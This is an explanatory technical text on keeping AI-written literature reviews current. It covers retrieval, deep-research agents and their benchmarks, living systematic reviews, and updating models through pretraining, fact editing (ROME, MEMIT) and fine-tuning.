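A context window of a million tokens holds about 125 full papers or about 3,000 passages of 250 words. With at most three passages from each paper, those 3,000 passages would come from at least 1,000 papers. OpenScholar's first draft uses ten passages, which take up about 3,300 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so ten passages cost less than three cents and a full window costs $8.

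Of the two options, only retrieval works for a collection that does not fit in the context window. It also makes checking easier, because a reader can compare a claim with one short passage. Retrieval also removes distracting text, which improved accuracy in tests by Bergamaschi and colleagues and by Ginsburg.

Retrieval did well in those experiments partly because the input already contained the right text. Bergamaschi and colleagues chose the correct section of each article themselves, and Ginsburg's method selected from the complete document. A search across millions of papers has far more chances to select the wrong text, and the model cannot recover a passage that the search misses.

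Whole papers keep each result together with its methods and limitations. The model can then also report something the user did not think to ask about, such as a high dropout rate. In the test by Polzak and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 did better with full texts than with abstracts alone. This suggests that the surrounding detail is useful to a strong model, although a passage search would probably lose less of it than an abstract does, since it can draw on any part of a paper.

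Supplying more text alone may not produce a better review. Chaudhry and colleagues found no reliable difference between reviews written with a long context and those written with a short one.

A system can also retrieve passages from a long document and put them back in their original order, so that a methods passage comes before the results it explains. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) tested this simple method in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*. With the same number of tokens, it did as well as or better than ReadAgent and RAPTOR, two more complicated systems that rely on model-written summaries. As context windows grow, a system can include more of the original text and condense less of it. The tests used question-answering benchmarks, so the result may not hold for a review that compares many papers.

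For a literature review, a system can use retrieval to select papers and then put their full text in a long context. It might search for the 3,000 best passages, identify the 100 papers that contribute the most relevant ones, and supply those papers in full. This would take about 800,000 tokens and cost $6.40 per question at the same price. The full papers include doses, exclusions and side effects that short passages omit, but the system can supply only papers that the first search found and whose full text is available.

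The choice also depends on the question. Ten passages may be enough to explain how physicists cool a nanoparticle, because a few good papers cover the main methods. Counting the trials of a drug that reported liver damage is harder, because some trials report it only in a table of side effects, which a ranking by relevance can easily miss. It is safer to list all the trials first, then check the full text of each one separately.

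## Search agents and reviews that are kept up to date

One search rarely finds every trial of a drug. The results mention older names for the drug, related trials and relevant authors, and each of these needs another search. A search agent is a language model that runs these searches itself, choosing each one based on what the earlier ones found. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity offer agents that write long reports with citations, usually under the name "deep research".

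### The search loop

Suppose a user asks which trials of a drug reported liver damage. A typical agent works like this:

1. It divides the question into parts, such as the drug's various names, the trials of each and the signs of liver damage to look for.
2. It writes a search query, and the software returns a list of titles and short extracts.
3. It opens the most promising papers.
4. It records what it found and where.
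5. It decides whether it has enough. If a paper mentions an unfamiliar trial, it goes back to step 2 with a new query.
6. It writes the report.

Deciding when to stop searching is hard because an agent has no direct evidence about the trials it has missed. It can stop when several searches in a row return nothing new, but that also happens when its queries are too similar.

The model's only record of earlier steps is the text in its context window, so the software resends the history at every step. If 50 searches return 2,000 tokens each and the agent opens 100 papers of 8,000 tokens, the history reaches 900,000 tokens before the agent starts writing the report. Over those 150 steps, the model processes about 67 million input tokens, which would cost $540 at $8 per million. Reusing the key-value cache avoids most of that expense, because each step only adds text to the end of the history.

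### Making room in the window

The simplest remedy is to delete old search results and papers but keep the agent's notes about them. In the example, removing the papers would free 800,000 tokens. The agent can reopen a paper if it still has the address, but a note such as "no liver damage reported" gives it no reason to, even if the paper's appendix lists raised liver enzymes. Deletion also changes the prompt, so the provider can no longer reuse the cache for anything after the first deleted passage.

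Replacing the whole history with a summary saves more space but has the same weakness as any running summary. This weakness is more serious for an agent, which is still finding out what matters. Meituan's LongCat team (2026) warn in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* that compression may remove information before its relevance becomes apparent. The agent may also repeat failed searches if the summary does not list them.

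An agent can instead keep notes in files outside the context window and reopen them later. The files stay intact, but the agent has to record the right details and look them up when they are relevant. FS-Researcher, one of the systems the LongCat team discuss, also keeps the original source files, so the agent can return to the paper when a note lacks detail.

Developers can also spread the work over several context windows. A main agent, or orchestrator, gives each subtopic to a separate agent, which does its own searching and returns a short report. Ten such agents could read 80,000 tokens each and return 1,000 each, leaving the orchestrator with 10,000 tokens to read instead of 800,000. However, the orchestrator can easily miss connections between subtopics. One agent may learn that two trials used the same laboratory, and another that the laboratory mislabelled samples, but both may leave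 these facts out of their reports.

### A system that divides the work

LongCat-DeepResearch, which Meituan described in September 2026, gives subtopics to separate agents but does not shorten what they write. Three planning agents first search briefly and propose outlines. Other agents merge the outlines, look for omissions and produce a plan that lists each section's scope, questions, required examples and possible sources. One research agent per section receives the whole plan, searches in its own context window and writes a complete section with citations. The software joins the sections, and a global editing agent reads the full draft and decides what should change. Local editing agents then rewrite only the sections assigned to them.

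The plan for a review of AI in portfolio management had 19 sections. The agent checking for omissions noticed that the plan left out the paper "Deep Portfolio Theory", and the final report covered it. Later, two sections described the same findings about stock returns, so the global editor kept the detail in one and had the other refer to it. The reference used "S1.5", an internal label that did not appear in the heading of the section it pointed to. The report also missed some topics that the benchmark required.

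The plan is fixed once the researchers start. If one of them finds that liver damage occurs only in patients taking a second drug, it can explore this in its own section, but no agent can add a section on drug interactions.

The LongCat team removed or simplified one part at a time and scored the reports on two benchmarks, which check them against lists of required content and other criteria.

| Configuration | DeepResearchBench II | ResearchRubrics |
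|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.7 | 79.1 |
| One planner and one reviser | 44.7 | 74.5 |
| One researcher for the whole report | 45.6 | 78.5 |
| No editors | 48.6 | 78.0 |

Planning made the largest difference, and editing made little. In another comparison, replacing a single search-and-write agent with the full workflow raised the previous LongCat model's DeepResearchBench II score from 33.1 to 48.7. Switching to the newer model added only another 2.7 points. Some of the workflow's benefit may come from the extra computation used by running many agents.

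### How much of a topic agents cover

In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the best of 16 agents covered 57 per cent of the expected material. The benchmark starts from 48 Wikipedia articles, two in each of 24 subject areas, and follows links up to three steps away to build trees of related subjects. Each of its 144 cases uses ten branches of a tree. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a research request for each case and a hidden criterion for each link, making 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per case. A report meets a criterion if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects.

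Breadth measures how well a report covers the ten branches, and depth measures how far it follows chains of related facts within them. Overall coverage for a case combines the two:

coverage = √(breadth × depth)

| Agent | Breadth | Depth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.1% | 61.9% | 57.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 49.1% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| o3 Deep Research | 45.8% | 54.3% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Wikipedia search | 46.6% | 50.4% | 47.9% |
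| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.1% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, its provider's web search | 31.1% | 44.1% | 36.5% |

Few people want 306 relationships in one report, so a score of 57 per cent does not mean that a reader would miss 43 per cent of what they needed. The scores are more useful for comparing agents. Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points higher with a search workflow that Huang and colleagues designed, but the workflow probably benefited from searching a copy of Wikipedia, the source of the criteria.

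Claude Opus 5 may also have benefited from criteria written by an earlier Claude model. Its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6 when Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) sets a task closer to a literature review. Each system received the abstract of a recent paper and had to write the related-work section, which places the paper among earlier research. OpenAI's Deep Research included 39 per cent of the essential facts from the related-work sections the researchers had written, and cited 19 per cent of their important references.

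Search was only part of the problem. Patel and colleagues also built their own system, which included 31 per cent of the essential facts when it ran its own searches. This rose to only 53 per cent when they supplied the important references.

No system in the study scored above 31 per cent, but this result depends heavily on one of the seven measures, which compares how often other papers have cited a system's sources and the researchers' sources. The overall score is a geometric mean (the seventh root of the seven scores multiplied together), so one very low score pulls it down sharply. Patel and colleagues' system scored about 0.01 on the citation measure and OpenAI's 0.12. Without that measure, Patel and colleagues' system would score 51 per cent overall and OpenAI's 36, reversing their order. The measure also penalises recent papers.

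### Why the questions need renewing

The answers to this test are public, because each related-work section is part of a published paper. A model that has trained on the paper could list its references from memory, so a high score would show little about its ability to find and combine research. Patel and colleagues therefore designed the benchmark to draw new questions from recent papers. Their main set has 63 questions, all based on papers from April to June 2025, just after the release of Llama 4, the main open model they tested. They also removed search results published after each paper, so that agents could not find the answer in later text.

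A set of questions protects against this only until newer models may have trained on the papers it covers. GPT-6 Astra's training data runs to April 2026 and could include all 63 papers. Patel and colleagues planned monthly updates and ran further tests on a set of 200 questions from November 2025, but that set is also too old for GPT-6 Astra. Updating the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time, since a later score may be lower only because the new questions are harder. To compare two models fairly, researchers have to test both on the same questions, based on papers published after both models' training cutoffs.

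### Is finding the evidence the main problem?

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, argue that models make more errors in working with evidence than in finding it. They gave nine models 100 business research tasks. In each task, the model had to answer eight questions, such as a carmaker's gross profit per vehicle, about each of eight companies or similar subjects. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 33.4 per cent. Failure to find information caused only 12 to 14 per cent of errors, while more than 70 per cent came from faulty or incomplete derivations and from mishandling conflicting or missing evidence.

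However, only one question in eight asks for a figure that a document states directly, so relatively few of the benchmark's questions test search alone. GPT-5.5 scored just 37.8 per cent on those questions. The tasks also specify which companies and quantities to investigate, whereas an agent writing a literature review must decide which papers matter. The systems in DeepScholar-Bench did badly at this.

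### Early results steer later searches

Every citation in a report can be accurate while the studies it cites are a one-sided selection. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this happens by giving agents the same documents in different orders. The test used 200 medical review questions with 3,169 studies, each scored from −1 to 1 according to the direction and strength of its result. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds. Some runs ranked studies on one side of the question first, and others ranked studies on the other side first. The average score of the studies the models read differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

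The effect was larger in a public agent, Open Deep Research, which investigated 36 debatable claims. After it had read two documents, the gap between the two orders was 0.58. About half the time, the documents it had read supported a different conclusion from the full collection. Paired runs started with the same query, but by the fourth search 64 per cent of them were using different queries.

These figures describe the documents that the agents read, not the conclusions in their reports, where the agents may weigh the evidence more carefully. The researchers also arranged the order deliberately, and an ordinary search engine would seldom list every study on one side of a question first. But a ranking by citations could come close when a few new trials contradict the evidence for a long-accepted treatment.

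Xiao and colleagues propose a correction that estimates what the whole collection supports from the few documents an agent reads. A model first predicts the score of every document. The software then adjusts the average prediction using the errors it finds in the documents that the agent opens:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × Σ (actual score − predicted score) ÷ (N × p × s)

Here K is the maximum number of rounds, N is the number of documents, p is the chance that the agent would choose that document, and s is the chance that the search would last until that round. If the agent chooses at random among 20 documents, p is 0.05, so N × p is 1 and each error counts in full. If the ranking makes a document four times as likely to be chosen, its error counts a quarter as much. The full method then scales the correction down, typically by about half, because a few unusual documents could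 otherwise distort the result.

On the medical questions, this reduced the average error from 0.174 to 0.158 and the gap between the two orders from 0.24 to 0.15. For the public agent, the error fell from 0.573 to 0.229, but the predictions alone had an error of 0.240, so the correction contributed little. The method also requires a complete list of the documents and the probability of choosing each one, which users of commercial agents do not have. These users can instead run the agent twice, once for evidence supporting a claim and once for evidence against it, and compare the studies it finds.

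### Where citation errors enter

When several agents pass information along, each can distort it or lose its source. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions. They compared sentences from each agent's output with the text that agent had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if it was unsupported by the text, relied on uncited text, or lacked necessary citations. For extracts copied from a page, they checked whether important context was missing.

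| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarise one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarise all the results of a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Write a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assemble and edit the final report (orchestrator) | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made few mistakes with one document but many when they combined several. The choice of model also affected accuracy. TrajectoryKit runs a small open model at every stage, and its orchestrator often attributed invented statistics to real sources.

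Cited sources supported 58.7 per cent of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5 per cent in MS-Agent's and 7.1 per cent in TrajectoryKit's. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7 per cent of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator. About three in ten of these errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes. MS-Agent sometimes cited the number of an internal note, which readers cannot look up.

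The tracing method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share of the blame. It works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If a researcher agent invents a result and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the orchestrator gets all the blame. This may help explain why AI-Q's researcher agents, which made mistakes in 70.8 per cent of sampled sentences, received only 14.8 per cent of the blame.

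Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. In the other, they gave it extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5 to about 70 per cent, but the standard errors are three to four points, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger. The second change uses up some of the space that short reports save, because it gives the orchestrator source text again.

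### Living systematic reviews

A review starts to go out of date as soon as its authors finish searching the literature. According to *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, a new study typically takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to enter a systematic review, and 23 per cent of reviews can become outdated within two years because they omit new evidence.

Reviewers keep a living systematic review up to date under rules they set in advance. They repeat the database searches on a schedule, perhaps every month, and screen only the new records against the original criteria. They also check whether journals have retracted any study already in the review. If a new trial qualifies, they extract its data, judge its risk of bias and repeat the analysis.

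The simplest way to combine trials weights each result by its precision:

combined effect = Σ (effect ÷ SE²) ÷ Σ (1 ÷ SE²)

Suppose the existing trials together show that a drug lowers blood pressure by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.1. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2, so the drug might have no effect. A new trial then finds a reduction of 3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.0. The combined estimate becomes 2.5 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 4.0, so the evidence now favours the drug.

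The authors need a rule for when such a change alters the review's conclusion. They might revise the conclusion only if the interval no longer includes zero, or if the estimate passes the smallest improvement that patients would notice. They would add other new trials to the tables without changing the conclusion. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, call for clearer criteria for updating Cochrane's reviews.

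Frequent updates also increase the risk of a false positive. If a drug has no effect, a single analysis at the usual threshold has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If the analysis is repeated as data accumulate, for a total of ten analyses at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 per cent. Authors who plan many updates can use a stricter threshold for each analysis.

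A language model is most useful for screening and data extraction, because ordinary software can run the searches, calculate the combined effect and apply the rule. Tools for finding new trials predate today's models. Koroleva, Olarte Parra and Paroubek (2019), in *On improving the implementation of automatic updating of systematic reviews*, discuss one that combined machine learning with suggestions from registered users. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* describes a newer workflow that imitates two human reviewers and was developed with 10 trials from a published living review. When two reviewers extract the same data separately, their disagreements show which items need another check.

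### Automated updates of published reviews

The most ambitious test so far used otto-SR, a system developed by a team that includes Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto. It screens articles, extracts data and assesses the risk of bias. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares it with graduate-level researchers:

| Measure | otto-SR | Human researchers |
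|---|---|---|
| Eligible articles correctly included | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible articles correctly excluded | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data points correctly extracted | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Out of 100 eligible articles, otto-SR would miss about three and the researchers about 18. Cao and colleagues then used it to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, so the difference does not show how many the Cochrane reviewers overlooked. In the updated analyses, two reviews gained statistically significant effects and one lost significance. A conference abstract with the same title gives the processing time as two days.

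Two people checked every discrepancy with the original reviews, and the new analyses used the checked data, so the updates show what otto-SR and human reviewers can do together. If otto-SR wrongly included 2.1 per cent of ineligible articles here too, people would still have to reject about 3,000 of the 146,276 citations, though that is far less work than screening them all. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers had not released the system publicly as of 2026, so other researchers could not easily test it on their own reviews.

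### Revising the old text or writing it again

When the analysis changes, an agent has to update the review's text, either by editing the old version or by writing a new one. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that editing often damages parts of a report that nobody asked to change. They had five agents write reports and revise them after feedback, then scored the revised versions. The feedback named one missing point, asked for a change of format, or told the agent to reflect and revise.

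The agents usually did what the feedback asked, adding the missing point in 90 to 94 per cent of cases. But in doing so they weakened or removed an average of 31 per cent of the points the report already covered. Even when asked to change only the format, they damaged 21 per cent. Across the three kinds of feedback, the average damage by individual agents ranged from 16 to 28 per cent.

Some of this damage may not be real, because a language model graded the reports, and the LongCat team note that such graders can grade the same content differently from one time to the next. The fall in citation quality is harder to explain this way, because Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68 per cent of the time after the instruction to reflect.

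More rounds did not solve the problem. By the fourth version, every agent still scored well below what it would have scored by making each requested change and keeping everything else. Perplexity's agent had preserved only 66 per cent of the points requested in earlier feedback, although that feedback was still in its context window.

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies. One turned the feedback into a detailed editing plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions. The table shows results for OpenAI's agent when the feedback named one missing point. The last two columns give the change from the first version in percentage points.

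| Method | Earlier points damaged | Coverage | Cited claims that the source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| Editing plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| Separate editor | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |

Both remedies protected the content but not the citations. OpenAI's agent used the small o4-mini model, and all five agents date from 2025, so current agents may revise more reliably.

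Writing the review again from scratch avoids patching old text. A new search may find studies that the first one missed, but it may also miss studies that the old review included. If the conclusion then changes, a reader cannot tell whether new evidence changed it or the agent read different papers. Chen and colleagues did not compare revised reports with newly written ones, so their results do not show which approach produces better reviews.

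A safer approach is to keep a table of the studies and their extracted data as the permanent record, and to treat the text as replaceable. Each scheduled search adds rows to the table, and ordinary software recalculates the results. The model then rewrites only the sections whose results have changed, using the table and the original papers, while the software copies the other sections unchanged. A program that compares the old and new versions can show a human editor every altered sentence and missing citation. Updating in batches may also help, since agents in Chen and colleagues' tests damaged less of a report when they received several requests at once.

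## Updating the model itself

Retrieval, search agents and living reviews supply new findings but leave outdated knowledge in the model's weights. Developers can also add new findings to the weights in four main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What changes | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | All the old and new text together | Every weight, from a random start | Little, but old text outnumbers new text |
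| Continued pretraining | The raw text of new papers | Usually every weight | Older knowledge, and habits such as declining to answer |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of questions with answers | Every weight, or a small added set | Recall of similar facts |
| Editing | One fact at a time | One or a few grids of weights | Related facts and, after many edits, unrelated ones |

Only the developer can train a new version of a commercial model, although some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. Anyone with enough hardware can train or edit an open-weight model.

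### Continued pretraining and forgetting

Continued pretraining takes far less computation than training a new model from scratch. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. If every citation that PubMed added in 2023 were a full paper of 8,000 tokens, they would total 12.5 billion tokens. Training the same model on them once would take about 1/1,200 of the original computation.

Training on each new paper once may not be enough, because a new finding often appears in only one document, and a model can't reliably learn it from that. Developers can have a language model rewrite each paper as summaries, questions and explanations, then train on those as well. Any mistake in the rewriting then enters the training data several times.

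The more serious problem is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during training on new material. Training adjusts the weights to predict the new text better, without penalising changes that make old text harder to predict. Because the same weights help to store many facts, these changes damage old knowledge. They can also remove trained habits. PLLuM, the version of Mistral Small 3.2 with continued pretraining, guessed at recent events that the original model had declined to discuss.

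Replay reduces forgetting by mixing old text into the new training data. If old text makes up a share r of the mixture, training minimises:

total error = (1 − r) × error on new text + r × error on old text

With r at 0.2, the 12.5 billion new tokens need another 3.1 billion old ones, so training costs a quarter more. Most companies do not release their training data, so outsiders who update an open-weight model have to replay similar public text instead. In medicine, replaying old text protects the model's general medical knowledge but also reinforces outdated guidance, such as any recommendation in a 2019 treatment guideline that has since changed.

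### Editing one fact

Editing is meant to avoid forgetting by changing only the weights that hold one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Its running example edits a model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME is now mainly of historical interest, but later editing methods build on it.

The researchers first looked for where the model recalls the fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal vectors. They then added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely, and restored the original vectors one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token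 of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Most of that effect came from the part of the layer that processes each token separately. ROME treats a grid of weights there, W, as a memory that turns a key (a vector representing the subject) into a value (a vector carrying facts about it). These are not the keys and values used in attention. An edit takes three steps:

1. Compute the key k for "Space Needle" by averaging the vectors that reach W in short random texts ending with that name.
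2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its description of what the Space Needle is.
3. Alter W so that k now produces v.

The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here Wk is the value the model produced before the edit, so v − Wk is the correction needed. C summarises the keys that W usually receives, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v. For another key q, the output changes by the same correction multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq ÷ (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. This factor is close to zero when the two subjects have little in common.

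ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer in 99.8 per cent of 10,000 tests, but that figure overstates its reliability. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual way of scoring edits with conditions closer to ordinary use. On one set of questions, ROME's success rate with a Llama 2 model fell from 95.5 to 58.5 per cent under those conditions, and to 41.1 per cent when the question was reworded.

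### Why findings are harder to edit than names

This method suits facts like "X is the director of Y", which have one subject, one relation and one answer, so the new director replaces the old one. The finding of the dulaglutide trial depends on the patients' young age, the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and it has a range of uncertainty. An edit keyed to "dulaglutide" could also change what the model writes about the drug in adults. There may also be no old answer to replace, since a new trial often only makes an existing estimate more precise.

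Even simple facts need more than one edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) acknowledges that MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit thousands of facts at once, has to process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates related facts correctly. If an editor changes the team Lionel Messi plays for, the model should also change the league he plays in, but not his mother's name. They counted only edits after which the model answered the direct question correctly, and only follow-up questions that it could handle before the edit. Average accuracy on the follow-ups was still 38 to 66 per cent, depending on the model, the editor and the set of facts.

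Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better, with LLaMA averaging 29 points more than with ROME. A literature review depends heavily on such follow-up questions, because a trial that changes the preferred dose may also change which patients can take the drug and how doctors should monitor them.

Newer editors have not clearly solved this. *SUIT* (2025) reports 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. After an edit to the singer Prince's siblings, for example, a tester might ask for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. SUIT, MEMIT and a third method, AlphaEdit, all scored zero on questions like this. The test itself may have contributed to these scores, since Cohen and colleagues measured 39 per cent for MEMIT on similar questions with GPT-2.

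*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that edits linked facts together, which raised scores on chains of two to four facts by 9.4 per cent relative to the best earlier method. But someone has to list the linked facts first, and for a clinical finding, making that list is much of the work of writing the review. In medicine, *Beyond Memorization* (2025) finds that editing only the final answer often produces superficial memorisation, and that editing the reasoning behind the answer works better.

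The damage from edits also accumulates. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers used MEMIT to make up to 2,000 successive edits to GPT-J. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell continuously, and the model lost some of the earlier edits, although it lost nearly three times as many with ROME. If each new finding needed one edit, 2,000 edits would not cover what is added to PubMed in a day.

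### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can add many facts to a model at once, but it can also make the model worse at answering questions it could already answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and simple questions such as where a place is located. Before training, they collected 170 of the model's answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size fixed.

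The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and the more of them it learned, the more often it got other questions wrong. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half the facts in the set are unknown. If the model learns everything, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.4 per cent. If training stops when the model has learned all the known facts but only a tenth of the unknown ones, the formula gives 40.1 per cent. Stopping early therefore protects old knowledge mostly by leaving the new facts unlearned, which doesn't help someone trying to update the model.

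The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown to the model. With early stopping, it still correctly answered 95.6 per cent of questions about the facts it had known best, but this fell to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the training set.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model which countries invented places were in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model's accuracy on facts it had known fell by 39 points after it learned a million places with realistic names, but by at most 4 points after it learned a million with codes. It learned all the new facts in both cases, so a lack of storage space is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

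The account of memory behind ROME also explains this difference. An update made under one key disturbs other facts in proportion to how much their keys overlap with that one, and the key for "Bergadena" is much closer to Milan's than a random code's key is. This is worrying for science because new findings mostly concern subjects closely related to familiar ones. A new drug often shares part of its name with older drugs of the same class, so training on its trials could damage what the model knows about them. Kaplan and colleagues did not test drugs, and their models had at most eight billion weights.

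They also found a remedy, self-distillation, in which the model's own earlier predictions become part of its training material. They first trained the model briefly on facts it knew, froze a copy, and then continued with the new facts while penalising any drift from the copy's predictions:

total error = error on the training answers + λ × distance from the frozen copy's probabilities

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their main test, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on familiar facts by about 15 points. Self-distillation cut that drop to about two points, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Unlike replay, self-distillation does not require the original training data. Training only the attention weights protected old facts equally well, but the model learned just 1 per cent of the new ones.

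The mix of training questions also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented biographies to control what a model knew. A few unknown facts did more harm when they made up an entire category, such as every university in the training set, than when the category also contained known facts. Adding a few known facts near the end of training reversed much of this harm. Training on a set of questions about a new technique, none of which the model can answer, is therefore riskier than training on a set that also covers established methods.

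### Updating models through commercial services

Users of commercial models have less control over training. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested the fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google on recent news, invented people, renamed software functions and changes to medical guidelines. For the guidelines, they trained each model on 50 questions that it had answered with outdated advice, then tested it on short patient cases that required the new advice.

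| Model | News, same questions | News, reworded | Guidelines, same questions | Guidelines, patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 16% | 16% |

One guideline had raised the age for routine vaccination against respiratory syncytial virus from 60 to 75 in adults without other illnesses. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave the threshold as 75 when asked for it. But when the question described a healthy woman of 72, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60.

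The models also had trouble combining what they had learned. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned them on the weights of invented people, then asked which of two people was heavier. The fine-tuning did not significantly improve their answers, which is a poor sign for reviews that have to compare trials. The models failed to learn when a fact applied, too. They memorised the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024 and gave the same figure for a game in 2030.

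If anything, these scores overstate the models' performance, because Wu and colleagues reported each model's best result from several lengths of training. With 50 questions, a score of 54 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points. All five models date from 2024, and the researchers mostly used the providers' default settings, so current services may do better.

### Training on contrasts between old and new guidance

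A training question can also include the outdated answer and explain why it is wrong. Huang and colleagues tried this for cancer care in *Dense Clinical Contrasts* (August 2026). They took current recommendations from American oncology guidelines and asked Qwen3-4B whether each was correct. When the model answered no, they recorded the answer it gave instead and how that differed from the recommendation. The "old" half of each pair is therefore the model's own answer, which may never have appeared in a guideline.

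Gemini 3.1 Pro turned these pairs into 2,530 training items in each of four formats. Three formats present one patient at a time and require a short answer, a filled-in blank or a choice from a list. The fourth, extended matching, presents several similar patients with one shared list of options, so the model has to identify the details that distinguish them. The researchers used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

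They tested the results on 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry, where the model had to work out a missing part of the cancer's stage. They also used HealthBench Professional, a set of real conversations with clinicians, to check whether the model's wider medical ability had suffered.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
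| No update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Lists of options | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Filling in blanks | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Retrieval of three passages | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Extended matching gave the best results, and did so again with Llama 3.1 8B. The grouping itself seems to help, since the share of correct stages fell from 64.8 to 62.5 per cent when the researchers filled each item with unrelated patients. Editing with RECIPE did almost as well on staging but badly damaged performance on the clinicians' conversations.

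The best version still got more than a third of the stages wrong, and some of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. The format of the training items could also narrow the range of details a model used. In one kidney cancer case, the version trained on fill-in-the-blank items relied on the tumour's nine-centimetre size, missed that it had invaded a vein, and gave stage II instead of stage III.

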